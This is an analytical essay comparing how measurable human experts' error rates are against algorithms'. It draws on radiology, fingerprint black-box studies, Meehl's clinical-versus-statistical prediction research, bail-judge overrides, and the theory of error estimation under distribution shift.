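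That doesn't remove the whole conflict, because the readers in the planting study did worse in the clinic even when both kinds of error count equally. They were wrong on about 25 percent of the planted cases there and about 20 percent in the laboratory. The choice of films may explain the rest. Hospitals learn of many cancers only because a radiologist recalled the woman, so a collection of known cancers may include too many that clinic readers caught, which would make their original decisions look more accurate than they were. The planted films, by contrast, were new cases in both settings. The location probably matters little, since *Radiologist Self-training* compared 562 readings of standard test sets by Australian radiologists and found no significant difference between those who took the test at a workshop and those who took it at their workplace, though both groups knew it was a test.

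The studies disagree about the direction of the error, but both found that laboratory scores can differ from performance in the clinic. So when researchers compare software with radiologists who read the same films in a laboratory, the human score is also a test-set result and may overstate or understate the radiologists' performance in real work.

### Black-box studies of fingerprint examiners

Researchers who want to know how often fingerprint examiners are wrong have to make cases with known answers, because no registry reveals who really left a print at a crime scene. In a black-box study, they collect prints from known fingers, send pairs of prints to examiners and score the answers, without asking how the examiners reached them. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) traces the best-known one to a scandal in 2004,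 when the FBI misidentified a print from the Madrid train bombings and arrested Brandon Mayfield, an American who had nothing to do with them. Two years later an FBI committee recommended black-box testing.

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of fingerprints each, assigned at random from a pool of 744. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. For the other 224, the researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar prints, to find difficult comparisons. Examiners saw the crime-scene print first. If they judged it usable, they saw the second print and chose identification, exclusion or inconclusive. They had several weeks to finish but couldn't go back to an earlier pair.

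The fingerprint examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The false negative rate was much higher, with examiners wrongly excluding 7.5 percent of pairs from the same finger. Eighty-five percent of examiners made at least one false exclusion, although 65 percent of participants said they were unaware of having made any since their training. No two examiners made the same false identification, so an independent second check would probably have caught all six.

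The 0.1 percent is the share of different-finger comparisons that ended in a match. The National Institute of Justice's article incorrectly describes it as the share of declared matches that were wrong. Of the matches that examiners declared, 99.8 percent were correct, so about 2 in 1,000 were wrong. About 11 percent of their exclusions were wrong. These two error rates would change with a different mix of same-finger and different-finger pairs.

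A second study, run in 2022, used an FBI database that had grown much larger and might therefore return closer lookalikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions*, analyzed 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. Each examiner received 20 same-finger pairs and 80 different-finger pairs, without knowing the proportions (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*). On same-finger pairs, 62.6 percent of the answers were identifications and 4.2 percent were false exclusions, with 17.5 percent inconclusive and 15.8 percent rejecting the print as unusable. On different-finger pairs, 69.8 percent were exclusions and 0.2 percent were false identifications, with 12.9 percent inconclusive and 17.2 percent unusable. The researchers found no evidence that the larger database had increased false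 identifications.

One examiner made most of the false identifications in the 2022 study, and without that person the rate would have been less than half as high. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* found a similar concentration of errors among 173 people who compared bullets and cartridge cases, about 80 percent of whom made none. The average error rate may therefore not match any individual examiner's, which matters when deciding whether to rely on a particular one.

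The false exclusion rates of 7.5 percent in 2011 and 4.2 percent in 2022 are not directly comparable, because the 2022 study included unusable prints in the total. Counted the same way, the 2011 rate was 5.3 percent. Same-finger pairs fell from about 70 to 20 percent of the test, so the prevalence effect should have increased missed matches. But examiners in 2022 identified about twice the share of same-finger pairs that examiners in 2011 did, which suggests that the 2022 prints were easier.

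### How to count "inconclusive"

Forensic examiners often answer "inconclusive", and their published error rate depends heavily on how researchers treat those answers. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, imagine a method that returns "inconclusive" every time and so never makes an error, even though it is useless.

*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) recalculates the 2011 fingerprint rates under several rules. It leaves out prints that examiners had rejected as having no value.

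| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Wrong on different-finger pairs | Wrong on same-finger pairs |
|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not an error (as published) | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Left out altogether | 0.2% | 14.2% |
| Partly an error (Luby and Kadane) | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Always an error | 21% | 55% |

Under their own rule, in the third row, Luby and Kadane attribute inconclusive answers to the prints if every examiner finds the same few impossible, and to the examiners if a few of them call everything inconclusive while their colleagues reach answers on the same prints. They estimate how much of the variation comes from examiners and count that fraction of the inconclusive answers as failures. The fraction was 20 percent for different-finger pairs. They call the result a failure rate because it includes failures to reach an answer as well as wrong answers. They also say that the published 0.1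 percent is hard to believe for any human judgment, given that people fail about 7 percent of the image puzzles that websites use to screen out bots.

How inconclusive answers are counted matters even more with bullets. Among firearms examiners who ruled out at least some matches from the fine marks on the metal, the false positive rate for bullets was 0.8 percent as published and 58 percent when every inconclusive answer was counted as an error. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, forbid examiners to rule out a match on those marks without having the gun. The examiners in the study who never ruled out a match on those marks had a false negative rate of zero for bullets, but this isn't evidence of skill, because an examiner who never rules out a match can't wrongly rule one out.

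Others object to scoring inconclusive answers at all. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) criticized a handwriting study for keeping them in the total, which lowered its false positive rate from 3.6 to 3.1 percent. *Reply to Kukucka* (2022) responded that the study had counted inconclusive answers neither as errors nor as correct. Swofford and colleagues want researchers to publish how often examiners gave each answer to each kind of pair, because two error rates can't convey all that information. This is the most sensible proposal, and the 2022 fingerprint study reports its results that way. The dispute is about what to call an error, so it would arise equally with software that can decline to answer.

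### What is hard to measure, and what nobody has measured

The most serious obstacle is that each expert judges few cases. In the 2011 study, the average examiner saw 33 different-finger pairs, and even a perfect score would rule out only error rates above about 9 percent. Black-box studies therefore measure the profession's error rate much better than an individual examiner's. Retesting the same people is also slow. For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) waited about seven months before giving 72 examiners some of their old pairs again. The examiners repeated about 90 percent of their identifications and exclusions.

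Planting cases has the same problem. At the breast-screening study's rate, each radiologist would see three or four planted cancers in nine months, so showing each of them 50 would take more than ten years. The hospital could plant them faster, but if cancers became noticeably more common, the radiologists would probably miss fewer of them, and the measurement would no longer describe ordinary work. Airports accept this because they want threats to seem more common. A program can read any number of test films without changing how it reads the next one.

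The results of black-box studies also depend on who agrees to take part. Most of the 169 examiners volunteered, and nobody has a list of all American fingerprint examiners to sample from at random. In the 2022 study, participants left about 9 percent of their assigned comparisons unanswered. If those were the harder comparisons, the reported error rate is too low. CSAFE's *Shining a Light on Black Box Studies* argues that these studies probably understate error rates because of weak designs and unsuitable statistics.

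Examiners in a black-box study know they are being tested. Luby and Kadane think this could bias the results in either direction. Examiners might be unusually cautious because a bad result would embarrass their profession, or they might take less care because no defendant's liberty is at stake. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value* notes that researchers have only limited information on how much evidence examiners require in real casework. Test cases secretly mixed into ordinary casework could provide some of that information. Ulery and colleagues think this is possible where casework is fully electronic, but may be infeasible where examiners handle physical evidence and must document everyone who has touched it.

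Some of the remaining gaps exist because measuring human error takes money and staff time. Evans and colleagues had to invent patient records by hand and keep them out of the official files, but they suggest that a hospital could turn the method into a routine audit. Fingerprint laboratories could learn more from ordinary work by having a second examiner repeat a sample of exclusions without seeing the first answer. This would catch many errors as well as help to count them. In the 2011 data, Ulery and colleagues estimated that two independent examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair only 0.85 percent of the time. Many laboratories don't do this, partly because examiners make so many exclusions. These gaps don't show that human error is unmeasurable, since a hospital may know its software's error rate but not its radiologists' because it has tested only the software.

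## What seventy years of clinical and statistical prediction studies show

Researchers have compared experts with formulas since the 1920s, and Paul Meehl collected the early results in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl asked which of two ways of combining facts about a person gives better predictions. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts informally. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines them, such as an equation or a table showing how often similar people reoffended. Either method can use any kind of fact, so a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn as well as a test score.

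Recht (2025) sets out the conditions of Meehl's comparison of clinicians with statistical rules in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. The question, such as whether a prisoner will break parole, must have a short list of possible answers. The clinician and the rule must have the same data, in a form the rule can process. The evaluator judges both by their average success over many cases. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions and never proposed doing away with them.

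### Burgess's parole study

The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on parole in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, including age, type of offense and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were favorable. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

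Prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Recht gives these figures for how often each kind of prediction was correct, with the tally predicting success for any man who had at least ten favorable factors:

| | Predictions of success | Predictions of violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
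| Burgess's tally | 86% | 51% |

Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the study differently in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They count three psychiatrists, who were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and markedly worse at predicting failure. They also put the sample at 3,000 men, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and say that the total of 1,000 in Meehl's book, which Recht also uses, was a mistake. In both accounts, the tally made a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists left some undecided. If those were the hardest cases, the percentages make the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

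A 1941 study by Wittman, on electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, found a much larger gap. Wittman scored patients on a 30-item scale and used the scores to predict which of five outcomes each would have, from full remission to no improvement. Based on the figures Grove and Meehl give for 343 patients, the scale was right about 81 percent of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45 percent. But many of the scale's ratings were psychiatrists' judgments, some as speculative as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. A staff meeting also decided how well each patient had done, and Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's earlier predictions influenced those decisions, which would have made the staff look more accurate than they were.

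### The meta-analyses

By 1954 there were about 20 comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction, and the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them. A later meta-analysis led by Grove, which Grove and Meehl summarize, pooled 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. To be included, a study had to test both methods on the same people, and one method's information had to be the same as the other's or a subset of it. The statistical method never had more information than the clinicians, and in most studies it had less.

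Grove took the median difference within each study and counted it as a win only if it was about as large as the gap between 50 and 60 percent accuracy. The rule won in 64 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and the other 64 were ties. (Recht's percentages, from the full report that Grove and four colleagues published in 2000, work out to 63 wins for the rule and 65 ties. Recht also gives the cutoff as about 5 points, but Grove and Meehl's example is 10, so there could still be a difference of several points in a tie.) The rules' average advantage was about 10 percent. Clinicians' training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies that clinicians won had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attribute those eight to chance and to the clinicians' extra information.

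Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis in 2006, limited to predictions by mental health practitioners. In their most stringent set, which had 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate overall than clinicians. Recht reports that the statistical method did better in 52 percent of the comparisons, the two were about equal in 38 percent, and the clinicians did better in 10 percent.

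These results concern accuracy, but the same studies also show that human errors can be measured, which counts against the argument for deference. They could not have found that rules do better without measuring clinicians' errors. Grove and Meehl used only studies that gave a specific accuracy figure for each method, so their evidence includes 136 measurements of human accuracy, each based on the same cases and labels as the rule's figure.

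Most of those measurements describe groups, though. Grove and Meehl imagine a clinician who objects that the studies don't apply to him. They reply that if 20 studies tested 100 clinicians and only one or two beat the formula, a clinician who claims to be an exception needs a track record to show it. This is fair, but it also means that a patient still doesn't know how often this particular clinician is wrong. A formula is easier to assess because another clinic can use exactly the one the researchers tested, although its patients will be different.

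### Tests on new populations

The second premise is that a measured error rate still holds when conditions change, such as when a rule is applied to different patients. The older studies did little to test this. Grove and Meehl distinguish between checking a formula on new people from the same population and checking it on a different population, but their criteria for including a study did not require either check.

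Some studies did test their formulas on new people. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The equation came from an earlier sample of students, according to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The counselors had the same two facts plus an interview, a personality inventory and several other tests. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes an admissions rule that researchers checked on the following year's students. But a new class at the same institution is a fairly mild change.

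Grove and Meehl respond mainly by argument to the worry that a formula may be less accurate in a new population. If a formula is 20 percent more accurate than clinicians in several studies, a loss of 10 percent at a new clinic would still leave it ahead. Formulas also tend to stay accurate when the weights they give to each fact change, and adding up the facts with equal weights often works well. New populations are a problem for clinicians too, since they trained in other places on other patients.

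Even if all this is true, it does not establish the second premise. Grove and Meehl defend the formula's lead over clinicians, but the argument for deference requires the formula's error rate to hold in new settings. Suppose that clinicians are right 60 percent of the time everywhere, while a formula is right 80 percent of the time where researchers tested it and 70 percent at a new clinic. The new clinic should still prefer the formula, but the formula's error rate there is 30 percent, one and a half times the published 20 percent.

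Their practical advice better supports the claim that machine errors are more measurable. A clinic that doubts a formula can have a trainee or clerk record the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred ordinary cases. With 300 cases and an error rate of 30 percent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The clerk could also record the clinicians' hits and misses if the clinicians wrote down definite predictions.

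Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, set a stricter requirement by including a diagnostic rule only if researchers had tested it on patients who differed by time, place or type of setting from those used to develop it. They found 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons between a rule and doctors. Their main measure of safety was what share of the patients cleared by the rule or by doctors actually had the disease. The two were similar on this measure in 36 comparisons, and in nine of those the rule raised fewer false alarms. The rule was worse in eight comparisons and better in only two, and in those two it also raised more false alarms.

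A study of 7,940 emergency patients compared doctors' own estimates with a scoring rule, the Wells score, for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The doctors identified 69 percent of the patients with clots and correctly cleared 70 percent of those without. The Wells score identified 68 percent and cleared 72 percent. The confidence intervals for sensitivity were equally wide, 65 to 73 percent for the doctors and 64 to 72 percent for the rule, because both figures came from the same 545 patients with clots. At least in this study, the machine-like rule's errors were no more measurable than the doctors' errors.

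The other study, of 8,138 patients, compared doctors with a more cautious rule. The rule caught 96 percent of clots and the doctors 71 percent, but it correctly ruled out clots in only 25 percent of the patients without them, compared with 69 percent for the doctors. Which did better depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan. Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences they found arose because doctors and rules used different thresholds.

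The results may be less favorable to rules than those of the older meta-analyses because the rules were tested on new patients, but there are other possible reasons. Many of the doctors recorded their findings on structured forms, which may have improved their judgment. The review also kept the two kinds of error separate, and 27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. The review doesn't compare each rule's error rates in the old and new populations, so it can't show how much they changed. Recht says that medical risk scores can stay in use unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within years.

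### Why scoring by averages favors the rule

Recht argues that statistical prediction wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by averages. The proof starts with a group of people whose recorded data are identical. Let *q* be the share of them who later have the outcome being predicted, such as reoffending. A forecaster who uses only those data must give everyone in the group the same probability, *p*.

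A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In this group, a share *q* of the people each score (1 − *p*)² and the rest each score *p*², so the average is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the forecast. The term before it is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the best forecast is *q*, the group's outcome rate.

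If 30 percent of the group reoffend, a forecast of 0.3 for everyone scores 0.21. A forecaster who gives half of them 0.1 and the other half 0.5, without any information that separates the two halves, gets a worse score of 0.25, so the effect of inconsistency can be measured. If the evaluator scores yes-or-no answers instead, the best policy is to answer "no" for everyone, which is right 70 percent of the time but misses everyone who reoffends. Recht shows that with any score of this kind, the best prediction depends only on the group's outcome rate. He calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines which procedure is best.

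The proof establishes less than "by definition" suggests. It covers only the best possible rule for a fixed set of data, and Burgess's tally was surely not that. It also assumes that the clinician has only the information the rule uses. Suppose a clinician can see that a group with a 30 percent rate consists of two equal halves, one with a 10 percent rate and one with a 50 percent rate. Forecasting 0.1 for people in the first half and 0.5 for people in the second scores 0.17, which is better than the rule's 0.21. Most of the clinicians in Grove's meta-analysis did have extra information and usually still didn't beat the statistical rules, which no proof could have established in advance.

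The formula also shows what can go wrong when conditions change, because a real rule has to estimate *q* from past cases. Under concept shift, *q* itself changes. If it rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the rule still forecasts 0.3, the rule scores 0.29, when the best possible score is 0.25. Under covariate shift, each group's *q* stays the same but the sizes of the groups change. Suppose one group has a rate of 10 percent, where the best score is 0.09, and another has a rate of 50 percent, where it is 0.25. A rule that forecasts both rates correctly averages 0.17 if the groups are equal in size, and about 0.22 if the second group grows to 80 percent of cases. Its forecasts are still the best available for every person, but the error measured on the original mix is now too low.

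Recht's larger complaint is that averages leave things out. A doctor or judge may consider benefits that nobody records, and the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average. Grove and Meehl answer the second point well. A patient facing surgery would ask how often the operation works and how often it kills, and wouldn't accept "you are unique" as a reply. Their answer doesn't address unrecorded benefits. But an error rate is itself an average, so anyone who wants to rely on known error rates has already accepted this kind of scoring, for people and machines alike.

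A group average depends on the choice of group. Grove and Meehl use Meehl's own chance of dying within a year as an example. The estimate starts at the rate for white men of 75, rises once they account for his damaged heart valve, and falls once they add his daily five-mile walk. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 possible groups, so 10,000 records would give fewer than ten people per group on average. Researchers can therefore know a rule's overall error rate very precisely and still be mostly guessing at its error rate for people like the one in question.

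### The broken leg

Clinicians often reply that they can notice exceptional facts that a rule ignores. Meehl had anticipated this with what became known as the broken-leg case. A sociologist's equation gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the movies on Friday night. If the sociologist then learns that the professor broke a thighbone a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast, the sociologist should ignore the equation.

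Meehl accepted that a clinician may be good at spotting exceptions such as a broken leg, but held that the resulting predictions need scoring like any others. Recht quotes him as saying that once the clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially". A broken leg is also an unusually easy exception, because anyone can see the cast and knows what it prevents. A parole board that overrides a formula because a prisoner seems sincere can't be sure that he is sincere, or how sincerity affects his chance of reoffending.

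Grove and Meehl then use the comparative studies to argue that clinicians don't improve accuracy by making exceptions to the rule. If a clinician and the rule agree on 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions, they are equally accurate on those 80. Any difference comes from the other 20, where exactly one of them is right each time. If the clinician is right on 12 of the 20, the clinician is four percentage points more accurate overall. Clinicians are almost never clearly more accurate in the studies, so Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' overrides tend to be wrong. This is slightly too strong, because in the many studies that ended in a tie, the disagreements must have split roughly evenly.

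Grove and Meehl also point out that most disagreements may come from the clinician weighing the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, rather than from special facts. Suppose that 4 of the 20 disagreements are true broken legs, and the clinician gets all of them right but only 5 of the other 16. The clinician is then right 9 times and the rule 11 times, but someone who followed the rule except in the broken-leg cases would be right 15 times. They therefore recommend a high threshold for overriding a formula. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

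Measuring how often one clinician is right to override a rule is possible but slow. If a clinician overrides the rule 20 times a year and is right half the time, the estimated success rate after a year has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Researchers therefore need a setting with many overrides and good records.

### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

American bail judges often see a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether a defendant goes free before trial, and they have overridden many of these scores. But courts learn whether defendants return for trial or are arrested again only when the judge releases them, so nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives this difficulty its name. Which outcomes, or labels, are recorded depends on earlier human decisions, so the labeled cases are not a random sample. Burgess's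 study had the same problem, because it covered men on parole but not those the board had refused.

Courts see how defendants behave only if judges release them, a problem known as selective labels. A judge may therefore learn that a released defendant was dangerous, but never that a detained one was harmless. The missing outcomes also distort the machine's score. Suppose two defendants look the same on paper, but one has a supportive family in court and the judge releases only that one. People with this profile will then look safe in the records, and an algorithm tested on those records will seem right to release them all.

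*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. The estimate comes from a simulation, since no court had let the algorithm decide. To deal with the missing outcomes for jailed defendants, this paper and *The Selective Labels Problem* compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, both groups of judges see similar defendants. A researcher can take the 90 whom the lenient judges released, whose later behavior is on record, and have the algorithm choose ten to detain. The researcher then compares misconduct among the remaining 80 with misconduct among the 80 whom the strict judges released. This method works only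 for algorithms that detain more people than the lenient judges do, and it gives no information about defendants whom every judge would detain.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, held release rates equal when studying judges who could override a risk score. Holding the release rate fixed matters because a judge may override the score simply to release more or fewer people, which isn't a prediction error. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the study covered a single American city from October 2016 to March 2020. Misconduct meant failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

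They estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges who release defendants at different rates. Suppose that among defendants with low risk scores, a judge who releases 80 percent sees misconduct in 12 percent of those released, and a judge who releases 90 percent sees it in 13 percent. Extending the line gives an estimate of about 14 percent if everyone in the group went free. The researchers repeated this for many risk scores and got similar results with several ways of extending the line.

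In a 2025 study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues found that judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points over what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rates, a relative increase of 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent beat it. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The study therefore supplies some of the evidence that Grove and Meehl lacked, by showing that useful exceptions exist and that a minority of experts can recognize them.

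The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding on cash bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographics such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. Age, politics and years of experience would not have identified the better judges, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A court would have to measure its judges' performance to find out which ones to let override the algorithm.

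The algorithm's error rate was also harder to measure here than the judges'. Court records show how many of the people a judge released went on to miss a hearing or be arrested, but they can't show this for everyone the algorithm would have released, because judges kept some of those people in jail. Angelova and colleagues could calculate the judges' rate directly but had to estimate the algorithm's by assuming that the pattern among released defendants also holds for those who were never released.

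## What happens to a measured error rate when the cases change

Anyone who relies on a test score in a new setting assumes that unchecked cases resemble the cases on record, which is much like the assumption in the bail study. The second premise of the argument for deference relies on that assumption being safe for machines.

Suppose a city hospital tests an X-ray program on 1,000 films. Nine hundred are easy, and the program gets 18 of them wrong, or 2 percent. The other 100 are hard, and it gets 20 wrong, or 20 percent. That makes 38 errors, a rate of 3.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.6 to 5.0. The program is then installed at a referral hospital where half the films are hard, so the error rate there is the average of 2 and 20, or 11 percent.

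The program's error rate on each kind of film has not changed, and the city hospital tested it correctly. A larger test there would only have given a narrower confidence interval around the same 3.8 percent. A radiologist with the same two error rates would also go from 3.8 to 11 percent overall if the mix of films changed in the same way.

### Reweighting the old results

The referral hospital can correct the figure without labeling any films if it can tell easy films from hard ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual method, importance weighting, which gives more weight to old cases of a kind that has become more common. Easy films have fallen from 90 to 50 percent of the total, so each easy film in the old test gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and each hard film gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 18 errors on easy films now count as 10 and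 the 20 errors on hard films count as 100, which makes 110 out of a weighted total of 1,000, or the correct 11 percent.

The correction costs precision, because most of the answer now depends on 100 films. A common rule of thumb gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry about as much information:

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

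With 360 cases and an error rate of 11 percent, the margin of error would be about 3.2 points. The real margin is closer to 4 points, because the rule of thumb doesn't account for results varying more on hard films than on easy ones. A fresh test at the referral hospital would need only about 240 labeled films to get the same margin. If the old test had included 10 hard films, the effective sample size would have been about 40. If it had included none, no weighting could have estimated the new rate.

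Real films aren't labeled easy or hard, so the hospital has to estimate the weights from the images themselves, or from a few recorded facts such as age. The weights won't account for any difference that nobody recorded.

Reweighting works for people too, but their samples are usually smaller to begin with. The average fingerprint examiner in the 2011 study judged 33 different-finger pairs, and after the same change of mix, those pairs would provide only as much information as about 12. Reweighting also assumes that the error rate for each kind of case stays the same. The prevalence effect makes this less likely for people than for a program with a fixed threshold.

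### Why no method works without assumptions

Concept shift is worse, because the new films may give no sign of it. Suppose the referral hospital has 1,000 unlabeled films, and the program calls 100 hazy ones bacterial pneumonia. In one scenario, haze is as reliable a sign of bacterial pneumonia as before, and the program is wrong on 5 of the hazy films and 35 of the others, an error rate of 4 percent. In another, a new virus causes most of the haze, so the program is wrong on 65 of the hazy films and 35 of the others, an error rate of 10 percent. The old test results and the new films are identical in both scenarios, so any estimate calculated from them must also be identical, and it will be off by at least 3 points in at least one scenario.

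Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an evaluator cannot work out an arbitrary program's accuracy on new cases without some assumption that fixes the right answers for them. This holds even if the evaluator knows everything about the old cases and exactly how common every kind of new case is. Covariate shift and prevalence shift are two such assumptions, but the evaluator has to know which one applies.

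A small example shows how much depends on the choice. At the city hospital, 50 of every 100 patients have pneumonia. Films are hazy for 45 of those 50 patients and for 15 of the 50 healthy ones. A program that calls every hazy film pneumonia misses 5 patients and raises 15 false alarms, so its error rate is 20 percent. At the referral hospital, only 36 of every 100 films are hazy.

If this is covariate shift, a hazy film still means pneumonia 75 percent of the time, and a clear one 12.5 percent. The program is wrong on 9 of the 36 hazy films and 8 of the 64 clear ones, so its error rate has fallen to 17 percent. If it is prevalence shift, only 10 patients in 100 have pneumonia. Nine of those have hazy films, as do 27 of the 90 healthy patients, which again makes 36. The program now misses 1 patient and raises 27 false alarms, so its error rate has risen to 28 percent. The hospital can't tell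 from the unlabeled films which shift has occurred. It could find out by labeling a modest number of patients, since 35 percent have pneumonia under covariate shift and 10 percent under prevalence shift.

The same reasoning applies to human judges. A radiologist who read hazy films the way the program does would have the same 17 or 28 percent error rate, and an evaluator with only unlabeled films couldn't say which. Unlike the program, the radiologist might hear about the new virus and order a laboratory test. That could lower the radiologist's error rate, but the evaluator still wouldn't know what it was.

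### An upper limit on the new error rate

If nobody can calculate the new error rate, it might still be possible to put a ceiling on it. The best-known result is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a yes-or-no task, it can be written as:

new error ≤ old error + ½*d* + *s* + λ

The old error is the error rate on cases from the original setting. The next term, ½*d*, measures how much the two sets of cases differ for a given family of programs, such as all those a developer could get by training one particular design. Any two programs in the family disagree with each other at some rate on the old cases and at some rate on the new ones. The term is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair, and estimating it requires no labels. In the opening example, if two programs agree on every easy film and disagree on every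 hard one, they disagree on 10 percent of the old films and 50 percent of the new ones, so ½*d* is at least 40 percentage points.

The term *s* accounts for having only a sample of films from each hospital. It grows with the complexity of the family and shrinks as the samples get larger. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the old and new cases that any one program in the family could achieve. If the hospitals follow incompatible rules, no single program has a low error rate at both, so λ is large.

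The ceiling is usually too high to be useful. In the opening example, the first two terms alone add up to at least 43.8 percent, although the true rate is 11 percent. For a very simple family (complexity 10 on the theorem's scale) and 10,000 unlabeled films from each hospital, *s* adds about 57 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, which puts the ceiling above 100 percent. Reducing *s* to one point would take roughly 60 million films from each hospital. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, call such bounds "often vacuous in practice".

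The more basic difficulty is λ. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens another part of the bound but keeps λ, noting that it is unavoidable in the worst case and that evaluators generally can't estimate it without labels for the new cases. Ben-David and colleagues expect the labeling rules to differ little in practice. That expectation is reasonable for two hospitals that diagnose the same disease by the same standard, but not after a new virus arrives. Chen and Xia propose an alternative measure of concept shift that can be estimated from samples, but only if the samples are labeled.

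Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that even a cleverer method can't drop any of these terms, at least when the task is to learn a good rule for the new cases. In one of their examples, each case is a number on a fine scale. The old cases all fall on odd steps and are negative, and the new ones all fall on even steps and are positive. The two sets can be arbitrarily close together, and covariate shift holds because no exact value has two different answers. A program that always answers "negative" is right on every old case and wrong on every new one.

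The example is contrived, but it matters in practice for rich data such as images. The same film almost never appears in both hospitals, so almost any set of labels is compatible with covariate shift. An evaluator can't test the assumption by looking for identical films with different diagnoses.

Nobody can specify the family of rules a radiologist might be using, so the formula gives no ceiling on a person's error rate. It does give one for a machine, but this is a small advantage because that ceiling is seldom informative.

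### Estimating errors from unlabeled cases

Engineers have nevertheless developed estimators that need no new labels. A simple one averages the program's stated confidence over the new cases and treats the result as the program's accuracy. Programs tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar cases. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) points out that the average can therefore make the error rate look lower than it is.

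Garg and colleagues propose using a threshold instead. If the program was wrong on 3.8 percent of the old films, the evaluator finds the level that its confidence fell below on 3.8 percent of those films, say 0.70. If its confidence falls below 0.70 on 9 percent of the new films, the estimated error rate is 9 percent. In their experiments, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The method assumes that low confidence is related to error in the same way on the new films as on the old ones, and they prove that it must fail for some shifts. In the new virus example, it would give the same estimate whether or not the meaning of haze had changed.

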